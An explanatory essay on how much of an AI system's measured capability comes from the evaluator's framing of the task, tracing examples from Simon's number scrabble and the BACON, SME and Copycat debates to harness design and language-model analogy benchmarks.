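# How much measured AI capability comes from the evaluator's representation of the problem

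## What a problem representation is and who supplies it

A problem representation is the form in which a solver receives a task. It includes the facts provided, the notation used for them, the division of the task into parts, and the required answer format. In AI tests, someone chooses all of this before the system starts. Researchers disagree about how much of the score comes from those choices rather than from the system.

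Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had a small game that shows why the form matters. He called it number scrabble. Nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, lie face up in a row. Two players take turns picking a card, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. Played like this it is fiddly, because each player has to keep adding up two hands at once. But the cards can also lie in a magic square:

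| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three cards does. The game is now noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A player who holds 2 and 5 no longer needs to calculate that 8 is missing, because 8 is the corner at the other end of the line.

Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, measured the difference. He had 80 students each play one of four versions of the game against a computer that never lost, so the best they could get was a draw. They had to reach ten draws in a row within 50 games. In one version, lines between circles marked the winning triples. In another, the students saw only numbers and had to add. In the other two, shared shapes or colours marked the triples. The line version was clearly the easiest, and the number version was among the hardest.

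Mental arithmetic was only part of the reason. The computer opened in what was effectively a corner, and the only safe reply to a corner is the centre. In the line version, the centre circle has the most lines through it, so students tended to pick it. Students who saw only numbers chose large ones, which seem to reach 15 sooner. When Zhang changed the computer's opening move to the centre, every student achieved the ten draws, and the shape and colour versions became about as easy as the line version, though the number version still took longest. Layout can also affect learning. In *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, people who had a better representation of noughts and crosses learned faster and found more general strategies.

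### Same information, different effort

Simon had two terms for this, and *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2023) traces their history. Two representations are informationally equivalent if you can construct each from the other without losing information. They are computationally equivalent if the same conclusions follow from each with about the same amount of computation. The row of cards and the magic square are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

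Waszek gives the example of a university that keeps its student files on paper, in order of student number. An archivist who has the number can find a file at once, but one who has only a name must search file by file, which takes time in proportion to the number of students. Re-shelving the files by surname leaves their contents unchanged and makes names quick to look up, but the archivists must then insert each new file in the right place and sometimes shift others to make room.

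He cautions that a diagram is easier than a list of sentences only for someone who uses it in a particular way. A novice and a trained geometer get different things out of the same drawing. A layout that helps a person may therefore do nothing for a machine, or may hinder it.

### Three kinds of help

Simon gives his readers the magic square, but finding it yourself is hard. Dou, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing different levels of interaction constraints for deriving visual problem isomorphs*, gave people twenty minutes to look for a better way to play number scrabble, with different materials for each group of 20. Hardly anyone who worked in their head or with pen and paper came up with a visual scheme. Nobody in the group given one set of nine cards found the magic square. Another group got the same nine cards and a square space just large enough to hold them three by three,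 and nine of the 20 found it. People who found the square improved their play more than the rest, although one of them never noticed that it turned the game into noughts and crosses.

Even without numbers or rules, the empty frame reveals that a three-by-three arrangement is worth trying, which is a good part of the discovery. Similarly, Dou and colleagues say that restricting people to one set of cards did not help because the restriction gave them no information about the problem.

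So there are at least three different things that one might call help:

- Re-encoding changes the form of a task and leaves its information alone, as the magic square does for somebody who only wants to play.
- Added information narrows down the solution, as the frame does, or as a note does that tells a programmer which file contains the fault.
- Work done removes a step from the task, as when a friend leans over and points to the card that will block the opponent.

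A rough test for re-encoding is whether someone with no idea of the solution could have produced the new version from the old by following a fixed procedure. If writing the help took some knowledge of the answer, the help adds information. The boundaries are not clean, and they depend on the task. The magic square is a re-encoding if the task is to play the game well, but it is the whole answer if the task is to find a good way of looking at the game. In 1992, three cognitive scientists made roughly this complaint about several well-known AI programs, arguing that the programmers had found the equivalent of the magic square before the programs ran.

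Simon's own work contains a borderline case. In 1987 he and the psychologist Jill Larkin wrote a program to explain why a diagram makes a geometry problem easier than sentences do. The program started from points and lines, but the theorems it needed were about angles and triangles. It found these through a slow search of the data, which Larkin and Simon treated as if it took no computation, since a person looking at the diagram sees the angles immediately. Waszek admits that this "might look like cheating", but argues that the diagram and the human eye together make up the representation, so the computation needed to imitate them in software is irrelevant. That seems right for people, who can already see the angles. In a test of a machine, somebody has to build the part that does the seeing, and it matters whether that part belongs to the system or to the test.

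### The parts of an AI test

Most current tests concern large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to text or images. The prompt is the input that a person or another program gives the model. The context window is the limit on how much input the model can process at once. Instructions, earlier conversation and the results of previous steps must all fit inside it, and the only other information the model has is what it retained from training.

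For a task with many steps, such as repairing a piece of software, the model also needs a harness (many authors say "scaffold"), the software around the model that controls what it sees, which tools it has and what it keeps between steps. A model and a harness together make an agent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader.

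Elicitation is deliberate work on prompts, settings and harness to get a model's best performance. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that develops methods for AI testing, uses the word a little more loosely in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). There it covers any effort to raise performance to the level that matters for the test's purpose, which may be below the maximum.

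The evaluator is whoever designs or runs a test, including the people who wrote its prompts, data and software. An evaluator can supply six things:

1. The relevant facts. The author of a physics exercise lists the weights and the ropes and leaves out the room they hang in.
2. The encoding of those facts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024), language models played noughts and crosses with the board as a list, as a drawing in text characters or as an image.
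3. The division into steps. A prompt for number scrabble might instruct the model to add up each pair of cards it holds, subtract the sum from 15 and look for the result among the cards that remain.
4. Memory. A harness can keep a list of the cards each player has taken and put it into the prompt at every turn.
5. Tools and feedback. A coding test may allow the model to run its program and read the error messages before it submits anything.
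6. The answer format. Anthropic describes a fault that an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench turned up: a task can ask for a script without naming the place to save it, while the grader looks in one particular place, so that a correct script fails.

In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) also list six parts, but for the harness alone: observation, context, control, action, state and verification. Their list covers the software while it runs, while the list above also includes what an evaluator fixes beforehand, such as which facts go into the question. Guo and colleagues say that prompting by itself cannot supply missing knowledge. That is true of improving a prompt's wording, but an evaluator who adds a fact to the prompt does supply knowledge, even if the technique is called prompting.

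Supplying a model with more does not always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which engineers at the software company Vercel kept the same model but cut its tools from 15 to two, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. The best encoding also varies by task, so Waszek's caution about diagrams applies to web pages too. Anthropic's engineers found that an agent summarising a Wikipedia article works more efficiently from the page's text, but an agent shopping for a laptop case on Amazon does better with screenshots, because the full text of an Amazon page takes up so much of the context window.

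### Why a score needs its conditions

Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. Leaderboards normally list the model and omit the harness. The harness determines what goes into each prompt, how the model's output is interpreted, whether to retry after an error, when to summarise old material and when to stop. The model keeps nothing between steps except what the harness puts back into its context window. If an agent at step 40 uses something it found at step 3, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the code that saved it.

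Their argument explicitly concerns long tasks and models of similar strength. On a short question the harness does little, and the evaluator contributes mostly through the wording, the choice of facts and the answer format. The evaluator also decides how to count successes, which can give the same agent very different but correct scores on the same task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of trials. If the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding in all three of three trials is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

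A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, not just what it did in one test. What it takes to "have" a capability is a harder question, and evaluators answer it differently. Reporting still needs to improve. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST writes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who change a harness, see a benchmark score move by a few points and have "no idea why it changed".

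### Two questions about any assisted score

What would the system do without this help? And would it have the help in use?

Evaluators usually study unassisted performance by ablation, which means removing one component at a time and rerunning the test. A large drop shows that the score depended on the missing component, but the model may still have the ability, because the stripped-down test may be a bad one. According to NAAIMES, a prompt that suits a model poorly "tells you little about what that model could do" with a suitable one. Anthropic goes further and advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

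Elicitation can also go wrong in the opposite direction, when an evaluator keeps adjusting a prompt until the score on the final questions goes up. Changes that began as clearer wording end up adding information, because they draw on knowledge of those questions. NAAIMES calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% unseen for the reported result, with a few separate questions for early experiments.

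Test conditions should match, as far as is practical, the conditions in which people will use the model, which NAAIMES calls external validity. Help given in a test should therefore also be available in use. An ablation can measure how much the help raises the score, but it can't show whether users will have that help. A bank that always runs its model with a calculator has little reason to care how well the model multiplies without one, even if removing the calculator would halve the score. A hint from somebody who already knew the answer is different, because nobody can give such a hint on a new problem.

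## The dispute over BACON, the Structure-Mapping Engine and Copycat

Herbert Simon, whose number scrabble shows how much a layout can help a player, also helped write BACON, a program that rediscovered laws of physics from tables of numbers. In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that whoever prepared the tables had done much of the discovering. They made a similar criticism of the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that works out analogies, and presented Copycat, from Hofstadter's own group, as a better model. Six years later, the engine's builders objected, among other things, that Copycat's designers had done the program's work for it.

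The critics found "high-level perception" missing, the process by which a person turns raw information into a description in terms of concepts, such as seeing a threat on a chessboard. They wrote that AI researchers usually did this part by hand, using what they already knew about the problem, and let the machine start from the finished description.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON is a series of programs for finding laws in numerical data. Simon, Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow developed it from 1978 onwards. Its best-known result is Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which he published in 1619. Under this law, the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun.

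The basic method needs only three rules, which Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, call heuristics:

- If one quantity rises as another rises, divide one by the other and look at the result.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, multiply them and look at the result.
- If a quantity stays the same throughout, report it as a law.

BACON applies its rules to the new quantities as well as the original ones. Its earliest version received the distance D and the period P of three invented planets, and the remaining columns follow from the rules.

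| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

Distance rises with period, so the program divides and gets D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. This new quantity rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again, and D/P times D²/P is D³/P². The last column is constant, which is Kepler's law. (Other combinations are possible along the way, and some of them just lead back to a quantity the program already has.)

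In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher of science Albrecht Heeffer says that BACON's developers openly stated that they had contrived these figures to fit the law. A later version used realistic figures for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn. It replaced the period with a number s, which works out as the planet's daily movement round the sun in degrees. The same rules lead to D³s², which is about 0.971 for all six planets.

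The arithmetic works, but Chalmers and colleagues object that the program received only the two columns that mattered. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of reading them, and he had to work out which were worth comparing. They accuse the program's developers of "20-20 hindsight" for supplying such a neat table. Two columns give one pair to try at the start, while ten give 45, and every new ratio or product adds more. The D column also already contains a good deal of astronomy, because nobody can simply read a planet's distance from the sun off an instrument.

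Heeffer found a plainer case in the law of refraction. When light passes from one material into another, such as from air into water, the sine of the incoming angle divided by the sine of the outgoing angle is constant. BACON's fourth version found this law from a table of sines. BACON's developers explained in a note that the program could not consider trigonometric functions by itself, so "we simply told the system to examine the sines". The fifth version received the lengths of two sides of a triangle instead, but the ratio of those sides is the sine. Three of the supposed sines in the table of sines, as Heeffer reprints it, are greater than 1, which is impossible for any real angle. They must have been calculated from the law, with the ratio inverted by mistake, rather than measured.

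In the terms of the previous section, choosing D and P adds information, and taking the sines is work done. But BACON came up with D²/P itself, and Langley and Zytkow describe inventing such terms as a simple form of representation change. Heeffer doesn't dispute that the program can find laws in the data it receives, but he rejects the claim that it explains how Kepler and others made their discoveries. BACON's creators had already allowed for some of this, guessing that scientists might spend only 1 to 10 percent of their time inducing laws from data.

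### The Structure-Mapping Engine and the atom

The Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, models one part of analogy. Given two situations, it works out what in one corresponds to what in the other, and what the first suggests about the second. Its input is two sets of statements, each consisting of a predicate such as "attracts" and the things the predicate relates. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system might look like this in a simplified version:

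| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| attracts(sun, planet) | attracts(nucleus, electron) |
| greater(mass(sun), mass(planet)) | greater(mass(nucleus), mass(electron)) |
| revolves-around(planet, sun) | revolves-around(electron, nucleus) |
| greater(temperature(sun), temperature(planet)) | |
| cause(and(attracts(sun, planet), greater(mass(sun), mass(planet))), revolves-around(planet, sun)) | |

The rows here are lined up for the reader, but SME gets each column as an unsorted list. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues explain how SME proceeds in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998).

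The Structure-Mapping Engine begins by blindly pairing statements that have the same predicate, such as "attracts" with "attracts". If two statements pair up, the things inside them must pair up too, in the same order, so the sun goes with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. Each item can have only one partner. Matching the "revolves-around" statements and the comparisons of masses gives the same pairs of objects, so these matches are consistent.

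SME may align two different functions, such as temperature and mass, if that lets a larger structure match. The temperature statement and the mass statement could therefore both match the atom's only "greater" statement, but a single mapping can include only one of these matches, and mass matches mass exactly. Among the consistent mappings that remain, SME ranks those that match whole connected systems of relations above those that match isolated facts.

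Finally, SME looks for statements about the solar system that connect to the mapping but have no counterpart in the atom's description, such as the "cause" statement. It replaces the solar system's objects in that statement with their partners in the atom, and proposes that the attraction and the difference in mass cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus.

Still, whoever wrote the two lists made most of the important choices. The sun has countless properties, but the list includes only temperature and the few that an analogy with the atom needs. Both lists also use the word "attracts", although one force is gravitational and the other electrical. Somebody who calls them both attraction has already noticed that they are alike. If the two statements had used "gravitates-towards" and "has-opposite-charge-to" instead, they would not have matched at the outset.

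Chalmers and colleagues said that SME's results were highly sensitive to how its inputs were represented, and that in every published example the representations were designed in just the right way for the analogy to appear. Forbus and colleagues themselves give an example of this sensitivity. SME can't match louder(Fred, Gina) with bigger(Bruno, Peewee), but it can match them when they are rewritten as greater(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina)) and greater(size(Bruno), size(Peewee)). Both versions contain the same facts, so the analogy depends on how those facts are encoded.

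Forbus and colleagues do reject the critics' statement that SME "is said to discover" the analogy between the atom and the solar system, answering that nobody on their side had said so. To discover the analogy, you first have to think of the solar system, which means retrieving it from memory. SME models only the comparison that comes afterwards. This is a fair defence, but it also makes the program's success less significant.

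### Whether a separate module could supply the description

A defender of BACON or SME could reply that this is just a division of labour, in which someone would eventually build a "representation module" to turn raw situations into tidy statements and these programs would work from those statements. Chalmers and colleagues anticipated this reply and claimed that it fails because perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking "even in principle".

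They argue that the right description of a thing depends on what you are doing with it. In one of their examples, comparing DNA to a zip requires describing the two strands that separate, while comparing it to a computer program requires describing the order of the chemical letters. A person may have one rich store of knowledge about DNA, but each comparison uses different parts of it. A module that finished its description before the comparison began would have no way to select the relevant parts. They therefore conclude that building a description and using it must happen together, and that any modular approach would ultimately fail.

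Their demonstration was Copycat, which Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter designed for puzzles about strings of letters. Researchers have since given such puzzles to language models. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what ijk changes to. The usual answer is ijl.

Copycat starts with little more than the letters and their order. Small pieces of code called codelets then run in a partly random order, each looking for a particular kind of structure. One may detect that b is the successor of a in the alphabet, and another that c is the successor of b. A third may group abc into a rising sequence. Other codelets mark letters as leftmost, middle or rightmost, or tentatively match letters in one string to letters in another. The strings abc and abd differ only in their last letter, and d is the successor of c. That suggests the rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor",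 which turns ijk into ijl.

Forbus and colleagues count nine letters and 15 relations in the finished description of this puzzle. The relations are three each for leftmost, middle and rightmost, four successor links and two groups, and none of them is in the input.

The same change can require a different description when the third string is different. For aabbcc, codelets may group the doubled letters, so that "rightmost letter" becomes "rightmost group" and the answer is aabbdd. For xyz, the rule can't be applied as it stands because z has no successor. This impasse can again raise Copycat's temperature, a number that controls how random its choices are. Codelets then break up parts of the old description and build others. In one possible result, Copycat reads xyz backwards from z, treats "rightmost" as "leftmost" and "successor" as "predecessor", and answers wyz. Hofstadter was proud of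 this answer and compared the way the program reaches it to a conceptual revolution in science.

Mitchell's review *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) still treats interleaving description and mapping as a central point of disagreement with SME.

### The reply from SME's builders

Forbus and colleagues agreed that building descriptions and comparing them affect each other, but denied that this makes the two processes inseparable. They noted that physiologists have learned a great deal by studying the lungs and the circulation as separate systems, even though the two depend on each other completely. They also pointed out that Mitchell's own book on Copycat divides the program into parts that build descriptions and parts that compare them.

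They used an experiment by Douglas Medin and colleagues to show how separate parts could produce the flexibility that the critics wanted. People saw an ambiguous figure with a hand that might have three prongs or four. Those who compared it with a three-pronged figure said that both had three prongs, and those who compared it with a four-pronged figure said that both had four. Separate programs could produce this result, even though it seems to support the critics by showing that comparison changes what people see. A vision program could first register some bumps, a mapping program could compare the figures, and the vision program could then re-examine the picture to answer a question raised by the comparison.

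Brian Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS already did something similar in physics. In one run it received a description of how the temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. PHINEAS had no theory of heat, so it searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found a case where liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME matched pressure with temperature and proposed a new process equivalent to heat flow.

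The proposal was incomplete because liquid flows along a path, and nothing in the brick's description was labelled as one. PHINEAS's knowledge base included the facts that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in a liquid touches the liquid, so the program could fill the gap and extend the match. It then simulated the new theory to check whether the theory explained the temperatures. The critics left PHINEAS out of their paper, although they cite an article by SME's builders that discusses it.

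PHINEAS is a counterexample to the charge that SME only works on descriptions tailored for it, and Forbus and colleagues list others. SME has worked on thermodynamics problems encoded by a teaching program, and on fables and plays that Paul Thagard, who had helped write a competing program, had put into logical form. The plays are better evidence that SME can use independently written descriptions, because Forbus helped develop the physics software. SME still needs the two descriptions to share some vocabulary, as he and his colleagues acknowledge. Even PHINEAS started from a behaviour that a person or program had already described in the right qualitative terms.

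The counter-attack on Copycat is their strongest material. Copycat can treat "successor" and "predecessor" as interchangeable because its designers linked those concepts in advance, in a network called the Slipnet. They also chose a weight for every link by hand, and a "depth" for every concept that makes it more or less likely to give way. Forbus and colleagues say that nothing constrains these numbers apart from what makes the program "work in an appealing way", and that this is exactly the hand-tailoring the critics had condemned in others. They devised a puzzle to show the consequence:

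If abc changes to abd, does Mercury, Venus, Earth change to Mercury, Venus, Mars or to Mercury, Venus, Jupiter?

Earth is the last item in its row of the puzzle, and Mars is the next planet out, as d is the next letter after c. If the order of the planets and the order of the alphabet were both written as "greater" relations, SME could match closeness to the sun with place in the alphabet, even if nobody had ever compared them. Copycat could not, however much it knew about planets, unless somebody had already linked those two concepts. They call mapping domain-general because the same procedure applies whatever the statements are about. Much of what people use analogy for is carrying ideas from one field into another.

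Forbus and colleagues also compared the sizes of the systems and their examples. Copycat has 26 letters, five numbers, 24 types of codelet and 26 predicates in all, while PHINEAS has 174 predicates. The brick example involves 88 relations, compared with 15 in the ijk puzzle. These counts refute the claim that SME can handle only tiny inputs, but they are less useful on the main question, because 88 relations can be chosen as carefully as 15. Hofstadter had also complained that SME contains no knowledge of heat or water beyond the form of the statements. Forbus and colleagues called that fair for some examples and added that Copycat contains just as little knowledge of letters. It doesn't represent their shapes, so it couldn't detect that b and p are alike when flipped.

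Copycat's supporters say that its principles are not specific to letters. *Probing the Emergent Behavior of Tabletop* (Hofstadter and French, 1992), a paper on a sister program about objects on a café table, says the principles are meant to carry over to domains of any size. Mitchell's review likewise describes Copycat as an illustration of a domain-independent model. The principles may carry over, but Copycat's successes are not evidence that they do, because every new domain needs new codelets and new links. *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (Burns, 1995), a review of Hofstadter's book, also raised the pre-written codelets as a potential criticism and suggested learning as a remedy.

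The two groups disagreed about what counted as a good result. SME's builders compared their program with experiments on people. Hofstadter preferred to judge whether a program's answers, and how it reached them, seemed plausible, and he thought he could do this by talking with a few friends. Forbus and colleagues objected that with this method "it is hard to find out when one is wrong".

Clayton Morrison and Eric Dietrich suggested in 1995 that the dispute was partly a mistake, because the two sides were explaining different things. SME is a theory of comparison, a single process that occurs in many subjects, while Copycat models one small task from the letters to the answer. On this view, SME can use prepared input, much as a chemist can use a purified sample, as long as nobody presents the result as an account of the whole process. But the two sides did contradict each other on the "in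 principle" claim, and this distinction doesn't settle who was right about it.

### AM and the language it was written in

AI researchers had a related argument a few years earlier about AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to explore mathematics. AM began with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and made new ones by generalising, specialising and combining them. Langley and Zytkow list natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers among the concepts it reached, along with the theorem that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way.

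In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's account of AM didn't match the program. They said it made AM's workings sound simple and uniform, while some of the important steps relied on special-purpose rules. Their complaint differs from the one about BACON because readers of Lenat's account couldn't tell what he had supplied. The BACON papers show the two columns, so readers can judge how much of the answer the columns reveal.

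Lenat himself published a more interesting explanation with John Seely Brown in the same year. AM stored its concepts as short programs in LISP, a programming language built around lists, and made new concepts by making small edits to those programs. Lenat and Brown concluded that this worked so well because LISP and elementary mathematics fit each other closely, so a small change to a program that defined one useful mathematical idea had a good chance of producing a program that defined another.

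Their example was equality in LISP, where two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Without the condition about the first items, two lists match if the rest of each matches, and the rest of that, until both run out together. Deleting that one condition turns a test of equality into a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is very close to the concept of number.

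AM's list of starting concepts did not include number, but Lenat had chosen a notation in which number was one step away, probably without realising how much that would help. The advantage disappeared when he tried the same method on AM's heuristics, its rules for deciding what was worth exploring. Those were longer pieces of LISP, and small edits seldom turned them into good new heuristics, so he developed a new language for them in his next program, Eurisko.

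### Which arguments hold up

The 1998 reply refutes the claim that perception and reasoning are inseparable in principle. Two processes can constantly influence each other without forming a single process, as PHINEAS and Mitchell's analysis of Copycat both show. A weaker claim still holds: a module that produces one fixed description, with no information about its purpose and no chance to revise it, will often produce the wrong one. Forbus and colleagues accept this when they say that comparing two things can change how people conceive of either.

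The complaint about hindsight is also valid, but it applies to what people concluded from the programs. BACON does find D³/P² from two columns, and SME does find the mapping in the lists. Neither result shows that the program could have produced those columns or lists from a night sky or a physics laboratory. The complaint also applies to Copycat. It builds its own descriptions, which BACON and SME mostly do not, but its designers chose every concept it could build with and every substitution it could make.

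### Three tests

Each side accused the other of tailoring the input, but for the most part neither ran experiments to measure how much the tailoring mattered. Their arguments suggest what those experiments would be.

One test is to vary the input, and BACON's toy table fails it quite badly. The program avoided a false law because the table left out a column, n, numbering the three planets 1, 2, 3 outwards from the sun. If that column is added, distance rises with n, so the rules divide distance by n, which gives 1, 2, 3. That ratio also rises with n, so they divide by n again, which gives 1, 1, 1. In two steps, one fewer than Kepler's law takes, the rules produce a law that a planet's distance is the square of its place in line. This law fits the invented planets perfectly but fails for the real ones, where the same calculation gives 0.387 for Mercury, 0.181 for Venus and 0.111 for Earth.

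The equivalent test for SME is to reword the predicates or add a few hundred irrelevant facts about the sun. As with an ablation, a drop in performance would not prove that the system lacks the ability.

Another is to use inputs that the designer did not write. *Bacon, Data Analysis and Artificial Intelligence* (Schaffer, 1989) examined the results of a real scientific experiment and found that they exposed weaknesses in an existing strategy for analysing data in any field. Heeffer did the same for refraction, using the figures that scholars actually had. For centuries their main authority was a set of second-century tables by Ptolemy. For light passing from air into water at incoming angles of 10 to 80 degrees, in steps of ten, Ptolemy gives refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35, 40.5, 45.5 and 50 degrees. The gaps between these shrink by exactly half a degree each time, from 7.5 to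 7 to 6.5 and so on. Real measurements are not that regular, and Heeffer thinks that Ptolemy constructed the tables with an old method from Babylonian astronomy.

A quadratic formula fits these numbers perfectly, and the sine law does not. Heeffer didn't run BACON on them, but he concludes that it should have found the quadratic, because an early form of its fifth version could fit such curves. Kepler had nearly the same figures, in a thirteenth-century version by the scholar Witelo, and decided from their suspiciously regular steps that Witelo had adjusted his measurements. BACON had a tolerance for noisy data, but none of its three rules could identify data as too regular to trust.

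The remaining test is to let the system build its own description from something closer to raw material. Copycat does this with letters, but it can't attempt the puzzle about the planets until somebody writes the planets in. PHINEAS partly does it with the brick. AM built nearly everything itself, but much of its success still came from LISP. So the evaluator also has to examine what the system builds with, and then test it on a subject for which nobody has prepared the pieces.

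## Visual puzzles rewritten as text

The first large language models could read only text, so evaluators had to convert visual puzzles into text. That made the complaint about BACON's tables relevant again, because the person converting a picture decides which of its details to include.

Psychologists have long used a visual test called Raven's Progressive Matrices to measure how well people reason about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing, and the patterns along the rows and columns determine what belongs there. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 could solve such puzzles without any training on them. GPT-3 couldn't process images, so they designed a version made of digits.

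### One puzzle in two forms

This is one of their items:

| 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The middle digit stays the same along each row, so the missing one is 2. The left-hand digits in every row are 5, 8 and 1 in some order, which leaves 8. The right-hand digits are always 3, 2 and 7, which leaves 3. The answer is 8 2 3.

The paper pairs this item with a drawn puzzle that follows the same three rules, applied to the number of shapes in each cell, their colour and their type. A drawing of that kind might show:

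| 1 white circle | 1 grey square | 1 black triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 grey triangles | 2 black circles | 2 white squares |
| 3 black squares | 3 white triangles | ? |

Here the answer is three grey circles. Even this table makes the puzzle easier than the drawing would. Someone looking at the drawing has to separate the shapes from the background, then work out that number, colour and type matter while size, angle and exact position do not. In the digit version, every relevant property has its own symbol in a fixed place, and the irrelevant properties are left out. Webb and colleagues say that GPT-3's inputs were "already parsed and disentangled".

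This is more than a re-encoding, because it includes only the useful properties and so adds information about where to look, just as BACON's table did by containing only two columns. A fixed procedure that turned every visible property into a digit would produce much longer cells, and most of the digits would be useless.

Forty undergraduates also attempted the digit puzzles, and GPT-3 beat their average on every type of problem, although the best student got everything right. The students' error rates were very similar to those of 80 other people on Raven's original drawings. Webb and colleagues conclude that both versions probably draw on the same core reasoning. That is reasonable for people, who see shapes without effort, and it makes the digit puzzles a fair test of finding rules. But GPT-3 accepted only text, so it would have scored zero on the drawings.

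Even among the digit puzzles, layout mattered more to GPT-3 than to the students. In some puzzles, one cell in each row contains all the digits from the other two. Shuffling the digits within cells, so that matching ones no longer lined up, roughly halved the students' odds of a correct answer and cut GPT-3's by about 94%.

### Scrambled alphabets and the argument about counting

GPT-3 also scored higher than the average of 57 students on letter-string puzzles, the kind Copycat was built to solve. One objection is that GPT-3 was trained on text that often includes the alphabet, and perhaps puzzles like these.

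Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried a made-up alphabet and larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They rearranged the alphabet by moving two to 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and its successor GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' scores fell sharply. People and models both did badly on harder puzzles.

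Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices in two ways:

| | Original | Gap in a random cell | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4's performance depended on where the gap was, but not on whether the symbols were digits. This is likely because, when the gap is at the end, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what language models learn to predict. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in a simple matrix for all nine positions, so it had not misunderstood the format.

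In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled alphabets tested counting, which language models were known to be bad at. They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One of the alphabets began x y l k w b f z t n. If b f z t changes to b f z n, the code can number the letters by position, so that 6 7 8 9 changes to 6 7 8 10 and the last letter moves forward one place. The same change turns p d i c, at positions 21 to 24, into p d i s.

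With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems, which was not significantly different from the human score. Without code, it did clearly worse. However, Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, so some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning. The counting explanation has some support from ten problems in which the model had to extend a sequence by a step of two. It got nine wrong, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the step.

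Lewis and Mitchell answered that counting is unnecessary. To find the letter after c in a printed alphabet, you can look for c and read the next letter. They had tested the models on this, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. This weakens the counting explanation for steps of one. But the models named only one letter at a time in that test, while a puzzle requires several look-ups before the model writes anything.

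Each side concludes somewhat more than its evidence supports. The altered alphabets show that the models' skill depended on a familiar form, which is a serious weakness in something described as a general ability. They don't show that GPT-4 lacked the idea of a successor, and Lewis and Mitchell's own check suggests that it understood the idea. The reply shows that GPT-4 could solve many of the puzzles with a code tool, but it doesn't show that counting was the only problem without one. With the digit matrices, the researchers turned shapes into numbers, whereas here GPT-4 turned the letters into numbers without being told to.

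For current models, most of this is history. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, ran the scrambled-alphabet test again in November 2026, with 600 problems at each step size:

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
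| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Humans had earlier scored 51.5% on steps of two. An unfamiliar alphabet is no longer a barrier for the best of these models, though it still is for GLM-5.3. The test uses only one scrambled alphabet, from a published set of problems, so it may have been in some models' training data.

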